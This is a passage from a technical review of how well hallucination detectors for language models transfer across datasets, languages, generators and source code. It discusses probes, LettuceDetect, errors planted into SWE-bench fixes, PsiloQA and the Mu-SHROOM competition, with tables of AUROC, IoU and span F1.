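|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Adding datasets helps, but with diminishing returns, and even with unlimited data the probe stays far below the 0.92 reached by a probe trained on the new dataset. The gain is smaller if some cosines are negative. It could be larger if the probe also learns to ignore directions that vary with the format. The assumption of round clusters leaves out this possibility. Lee and colleagues propose building a detector from the mean shifts of several reference datasets but leave it for future work.

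Training probes on more datasets may help them transfer, but these experiments don't settle the question. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes, trained on two datasets, did little better than guessing on a third. Srey and colleagues trained probes on their pool of benchmarks and applied them to long factual texts, scoring each claim separately, which is closer to span-level detection. They report that the probes transferred reasonably well and came close to probes trained on the target task.

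A good score on a mixed test set isn't evidence of transfer if the detector was trained on the same mixture. The probes in the pilot study for CHORD, by Deng and colleagues, handled seven datasets at once, but every test dataset was also in the training data.

### Arabic and English

Translating a dataset changes almost everything about the text except its subject. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and kept 772 questions after translation. Six models answered the questions in each language, and GPT-4o labelled the answers.

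For each answer, the detector measures how much the hidden states and attention patterns change from one layer to the next, instead of using the raw hidden states. A small neural network then classifies the answer using these measurements and statistics of the token probabilities.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
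| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |

The detector on Phi-4-mini lost almost no performance in either direction, while the one on SILMA fell below chance in both. ALLaM and SILMA are the two models built mainly for Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly. This is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it.

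The transfer also needed unlabeled data from the new language. Arabic token probabilities are lower and more spread out than English ones, so the researchers rescaled each language's features separately, using the whole test set. The detector therefore needs a batch of answers in the new language before it can score the first one.

They also tested a change of dataset within Arabic, using HalluScore. Detectors trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA often did better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROC was 0.718 compared with 0.570. This is probably because HalluScore has too few right answers. Phi-4-mini's F1 was 97.77 percent in every training run, which is what a detector gets by flagging every answer when 197 of the 206 test answers are wrong. With only nine right answers, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1. Both datasets contain questions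 built around common misconceptions, so this is a fairly mild change of domain.

### What this leaves open for spans

Most of these results are for whole answers, and it isn't obvious whether span-level detectors would transfer better or worse. They could transfer better, because spans often vary less in form across domains than the answers in Vaddi and Vaddi's datasets do. A wrong answer is a sentiment label in one dataset and an option letter in another, but an invented court case in a legal memo looks much like an invented study in a medical answer. Both are citations, which the probes of Obeso and colleagues learned to check.

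They could also do worse, because general signs that a question is hard don't help to separate a wrong date from the right ones around it. SpikeScore's follow-up conversation is about the whole answer, so it can't separate them unless one questions the model about each name and date separately, with up to 19 extra responses for each. The classification datasets can't help either, because an answer of one word or letter has no spans to tell apart.

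The best direct evidence is at the token level. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* trains a network that processes tokens in both directions. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.840 after training on all six generators, and averaged 0.808 when the test generator was left out of training. After training on PsiloQA instead, it was 0.744. Switching to a different training dataset therefore lowered AUROC about three times as much as leaving out the test generator.

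The reverse transfer, from RAGTruth to PsiloQA, scored only 0.634, even though RAGTruth supplied three times as many training examples. The paper attributes this to label density, since hallucinations make up 53 percent of PsiloQA and 5.6 percent of RAGTruth. The datasets also differ in their labelling rules and supplied documents, so neither transfer score isolates the effect of the subject.

Existing data would allow a cleaner test. One could train a probe on all the LongFact++ answers except the legal ones, then compare its span-max AUROC on legal test answers with that of a probe trained on data that included legal text.

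## Detectors that read only the text: from documents to source code

A text-based detector is a separate network trained to mark unsupported words. Unlike a probe, which is tied to the network whose hidden states it was fitted to, it needs only the source document, the question and the finished answer. It can therefore run on any generator's text, including text from a model behind a closed API, but it may still be inaccurate on a new generator or subject. The figures below are span-level unless stated otherwise.

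### How LettuceDetect marks a span

Kovács and Recski (2025) used the encoder ModernBERT to build LettuceDetect, the text classifier that Rathmayr and colleagues combined with their probe. An encoder does not generate text, and its hidden state for each token depends on the words both before and after that token.

The encoder processes the source passages, the question and the answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. A final layer gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. Kovács and Recski trained the whole network on RAGTruth, labeling answer tokens 1 inside a marked span and 0 elsewhere. The training loss covers only the answer tokens.

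The detector produces spans by joining neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5. In one RAGTruth example, a passage explains that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75 percent of the data, but the answer says "the highest 75% of the data". If the detector gives "highest" 0.8, "75" 0.7, "%" 0.6 and the words around them less than 0.3, it marks "highest 75%", as the annotators did. If "75" scored 0.4 instead, the detector would mark "highest" and "%" as two separate spans and miss the number.

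Span F1 measures the overlap, in characters, between the text a detector marks and the text annotators marked. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", only the birthplace is wrong, so the correct span is "Ramos Mejia", which has 11 characters. A detector that marks "in Ramos Mejia" has marked 14 characters, 11 of them correctly, so its precision is 11/14, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 11/(14 + 11) = 0.88. If it also marks the 13 characters of "March 9, 1941", its F1 falls to 2 × 11/(27 + 11) = 0.58.

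Some papers instead report intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. In the second case, the IoU is 11/27, or 0.41.

The larger version of LettuceDetect, with 396 million parameters, reached a span F1 of 0.589 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.527 for the Llama 2 detector of Niu and colleagues and 0.283 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. LettuceDetect did best on answers to questions (0.644) and worst on news summaries (0.446). Its training data included outputs from all six RAGTruth generators, but its answer-level AUROC still ranged from 0.731 on GPT-3.5 to 0.885 on Llama-2-13B.

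### Planting errors in correct answers

RAGTruth contains no source code or output from developer tools, and coding assistants work from both. Nobody had marked unsupported spans in enough text of that kind to train a detector. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) made such data in *Beyond Document Grounding* by adding errors to correct answers.

The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub with the fixes that programmers wrote for them. The programmer's fix serves as the correct answer and appears as a whole function, as the changed lines, or as an instruction to replace one piece of text with another. For half of the examples, the language model Gemma 4 31B proposed a small replacement. Some change a value or a condition, some add behaviour that nobody asked for, and some swap a real method for an invented one with a plausible name.

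A program makes the replacement, so the position of the error is known exactly. If the error is an invented function in `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, the label covers only `set_active_device`. The program rejected about half of the attempts, for example because the edit was too large or the invented name already occurred in the supplied code.

A correct fix may call functions defined in files that the detector doesn't get. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the definitions of the functions the answer uses and looked up the documentation of outside libraries. Otherwise, many real functions would have looked invented.

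They built four more sets in a similar way, from the output of developer tools, research papers, README files and Wikipedia articles. Another model, Qwen 3.6 35B, planted the errors in these sets and wrote the correct answers where the source had none. The five sets have 74,285 examples, about half with errors. The test examples come from code repositories, papers and articles that are not in the training data.

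The researchers reviewed all 2,038 test examples for code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging possible problems. They dropped 23 examples and tightened 235 span boundaries. The labels in the other four sets passed only automatic checks.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small generative model, to list the unsupported spans in an answer. Its input can be up to 32,768 tokens long. They also trained an encoder with 307 million parameters in the same way as LettuceDetect. They trained both detectors on the new data together with RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

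### Results on source code

| Detector, tested on code | Precision | Recall | Span F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 | 0.684 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 | 0.691 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B), prompted | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 | 0.700 |
| New encoder | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.508 | 0.770 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.835 |

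LettuceDetect's answer-level F1 of 0.684 is barely above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every answer, since half of the test answers contain an error.

The two prompted models, which had no training for this task, found half or more of the wrong characters, but about 87 percent of what they marked was correct code. According to Kovács and colleagues, they often flagged newly written lines as unsupported. A detail missing from the source is suspicious in a summary, but a bug fix has to contain lines that are missing from the repository, so a detector must check whether the new lines do what the request asked. LettuceDetect learned from documents, where this problem does not arise.

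A high span F1 is also harder to reach on code because errors take up so little of the text. The answers average about 1,800 characters, and the faulty ones average just under two labelled error spans. If 50 of 100 answers each contain 60 wrong characters, a detector that finds all 3,000 but also marks one correct 100-character line in each of the 100 answers has a precision of 3,000/13,000, or 0.23, and an F1 of 0.38.

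LettuceDetect may also have lacked some of the evidence, because its training inputs had at most 4,096 tokens and the context for a code answer can be much longer.

### The subject or the planted errors?

The new detectors had two advantages over LettuceDetect on this test. They had been trained on code and on errors planted by the same procedure as the test errors.

Planted errors can leave traces that a detector learns to use. In the code examples, a programmer wrote the correct text and Gemma wrote the error, so a detector could score well by spotting a model's phrase in a person's code. It could also learn that a name without a definition is very probably wrong, because the researchers added the definitions of real functions and rejected invented names that were in the context. A programmer who gives such a detector only one file would get false alarms on real functions defined in other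 files. The trained detectors also learned that the marked spans are short and few.

The scores on the other sets roughly indicate how much each advantage matters. In the first column, gpt-oss-120b uses one general prompt for every set, so its score on code is lower than in the table above.

| Test set | Errors | gpt-oss-120b, prompted | New encoder | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
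| Code | Planted | 0.177 | 0.508 | 0.602 |
| Tool output | Planted | 0.331 | 0.588 | 0.719 |
| Research papers | Planted | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.749 |
| README files | Planted | 0.666 | 0.751 | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia | Planted | 0.658 | 0.708 | 0.817 |
| PsiloQA | Natural | not tested | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | not tested | 0.528 | 0.574 |

The prompted model was not trained on this data's planted errors, yet it found them fairly well in papers, README files and Wikipedia articles. Its score on code was more than 0.4 lower, so the subject matters a great deal, although some of the drop is probably because code contains few wrong characters.

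Training also helped on the three document sets, where the fine-tuned Qwen model's F1 was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the prompted one's. Some of this gain must come from learning how the errors were planted and labelled. On code the gain was 0.43, or 0.39 over gpt-oss with a prompt written for code. If learning the planting procedure accounted for 0.2 on code too, about half of the gain would come from learning the subject. This is a rough guess, because differences in F1 aren't strictly additive.

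A direct test would be to run the original LettuceDetect on the planted errors in the Wikipedia articles. If it scored near 0.6 there, its 0.17 on code would be mostly due to the subject rather than to the errors being planted. Training the new detector on everything except code would also help. Kovács and colleagues report neither experiment.

The closest thing to a test on natural errors is RAGTruth, where the fine-tuned Qwen model has an answer-level F1 of 0.818, compared with 0.792 for LettuceDetect-large. This shows that one small model can handle both code and ordinary documents. The score is weak evidence on whether training on planted errors helps to find natural ones, because the model also trained on RAGTruth. Its span-level F1 was 0.574, slightly below the original LettuceDetect's 0.589, so about 66,000 new training examples, roughly half of them with planted errors, brought no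 visible gain in locating natural errors in documents.

For code, there is no test on natural errors. A coding model's real mistakes may be spread over several lines or come from misunderstanding the request, which probably makes them harder to find than a swapped name or value. Kovács and colleagues found that the hardest cases were errors of intent, such as a wrong condition that uses real names from the repository.

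### PsiloQA

In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built the PsiloQA dataset to collect natural errors without the cost of human annotation. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other language models then answered the questions from memory, without seeing the passages. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and marked the words that conflicted with it. The dataset has 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples.

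Three people marked 100 of the English test examples by hand. The average IoU was 0.768 between pairs of annotators and 0.710 between their combined marks and GPT-4o's. A detector with an IoU around 0.7 on English is therefore about as close to GPT-4o's labels as the annotators' combined marks were.

PsiloQA has 24 generators, ranging from 135 million to about 9 billion parameters, but ten of its 14 languages have only one generator each. The Arabic answers all come from one model and the Swedish answers from another, so a difference between Arabic and Swedish scores could be due to the language or the model.

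LettuceDetect did badly on this data. For English, Rykov and colleagues compared the smaller LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, with the same kind of encoder trained on PsiloQA:

| Detector, tested on English PsiloQA | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no training | 0.457 | 0.594 |
| ModernBERT trained on RAGTruth (LettuceDetect) | 0.433 | 0.542 |
| ModernBERT trained on PsiloQA | 0.682 | 0.816 |
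| mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, trained on PsiloQA | 0.707 | 0.849 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, calculated here over single characters. About half of the English text in PsiloQA is wrong, so a random ranking would score around 0.5, and LettuceDetect did barely better.

Two other uncertainty scores had exactly the same IoU in English as the 0.457 in the first row, and all three also matched each other in Finnish and in Hindi. The most likely explanation is that the thresholds were so low that each method marked the whole answer. If so, LettuceDetect did slightly worse in English than a rule that marks everything.

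The second and third rows use the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training data. But the training sets differ in several ways at once. PsiloQA has four times as many examples, shorter answers and far more errors per answer, and it uses different generators and a different labelling rule.

### Languages and generators left out of training

Rykov and colleagues compared a detector trained on all 14 PsiloQA languages with 14 detectors trained on one language each. The joint detector had a higher IoU in every language except English, and the average gain over all 14 was 0.076. German, which had the fewest examples, gained the most, from 0.397 to 0.550. Data in other languages clearly helps, but German was still in the joint training set, and Rykov and colleagues don't report a test on a language or generator left out of the training data.

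They also tested on three other English datasets. Each cell gives IoU, then average precision, for a multilingual encoder trained on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the English part of PsiloQA, or both.

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Bench | 0.145 / 0.186 | 0.143 / 0.231 | 0.149 / 0.174 |
| HalluEntity | 0.281 / 0.409 | 0.308 / 0.563 | 0.255 / 0.634 |
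| Mu-SHROOM, English | 0.403 / 0.465 | 0.585 / 0.702 | 0.559 / 0.673 |

HalluEntity comes closest to testing a new generator, because ChatGPT wrote its biographies and isn't among PsiloQA's generators. The detector trained on PsiloQA did much worse there than on PsiloQA, but the subject, the length of the texts and the share of wrong words changed too. The detector did best on Mu-SHROOM, whose generators are the same models that wrote PsiloQA's answers. That result is mainly a reassuring check on PsiloQA's cheap labels, because it shows that a detector trained on GPT-4o's marks can also predict those of human annotators.

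### Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM, a public competition in 2025, had 43 teams and covered the same 14 languages as PsiloQA (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). For each question about a Wikipedia page, the organisers had open models write several answers and picked one that seemed to contain errors. At least three people then marked the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct. The answers come from 38 models.

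The annotators often disagreed, with overlap in the test data ranging from 0.49 for English to 0.87 for Italian. English had more annotators per answer than most languages, and overlap falls whenever one of them marks text the others didn't. Still, a detector's IoU of 0.58 on English looks less poor next to the annotators' 0.49.

For Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi, the organisers released no labelled data before the test. This resembles a test on languages left out of training, though teams were free to use other data. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system trained on the labelled data in the other languages and reports good results on Catalan and Farsi. In Chinese, the system did slightly worse than marking the entire answer as hallucinated, a rule that scores well when the organisers have chosen answers that look wrong.

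A detector that only prompts existing models needs no training data, so it should lose less accuracy on a new language. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one language model propose spans and three others vote on them. Their system came first in Basque, third in Czech and Farsi, and first in Arabic, the only one of the four with labelled data. As with hidden-state detectors, this suggests that a method without training can be the safer choice on unfamiliar material, but prompted judges did very badly on code.

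The ranking doesn't show how systems did on each generator. Vázquez and colleagues also report that the best systems were no better than chance on the hardest answers.

### Newer and larger generators

One text-based detector has been tested with each generator left out of training in turn. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* computes 33 measurements per word, such as whether the word appears in the source and how improbable it is under a small language model. A small recurrent network turns these into token scores. Its AUROC on RAGTruth fell from 0.840 to an average of 0.808 on the left-out generators.

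A new generator may reduce AUROC by less than this difference, because the 0.840 pools the text of all six generators, while the 0.808 averages six separate results. Pooling raises AUROC when error rates differ between generators. In the answer-level tests of Rathmayr and colleagues, LettuceDetect's pooled AUROC was 0.038 higher than its average over the six, with no generator left out, so pooling could account for the whole difference of 0.032.

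In the same paper, detection was worst when GPT-4 was the held-out generator, with an AUROC of 0.781. GPT-4 was the most capable of the six generators and made the fewest errors. All six date from 2023, so this is old evidence about how well such detectors work on strong models.

The data of Kovács and colleagues includes more recent text, because Qwen 3.6, a 2026 model, wrote many of the correct answers. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.72 to 0.87 on the four sets where Qwen planted the errors. Because those errors were deliberate, the scores show only that the detector works on a recent model's style of writing. PsiloQA includes a few models from late 2024 and 2025, all of them small. The organisers of Mu-SHROOM have since turned to models that process images, in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026).

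None of these collections contains the natural mistakes of a large model from 2025 or 2026. Such a model probably makes fewer mistakes, which lowers a detector's precision even if it ranks the words equally well. A few hundred answers from one current model, written from supplied documents and marked by people under RAGTruth's rules, would be enough to test LettuceDetect on that model without retraining.
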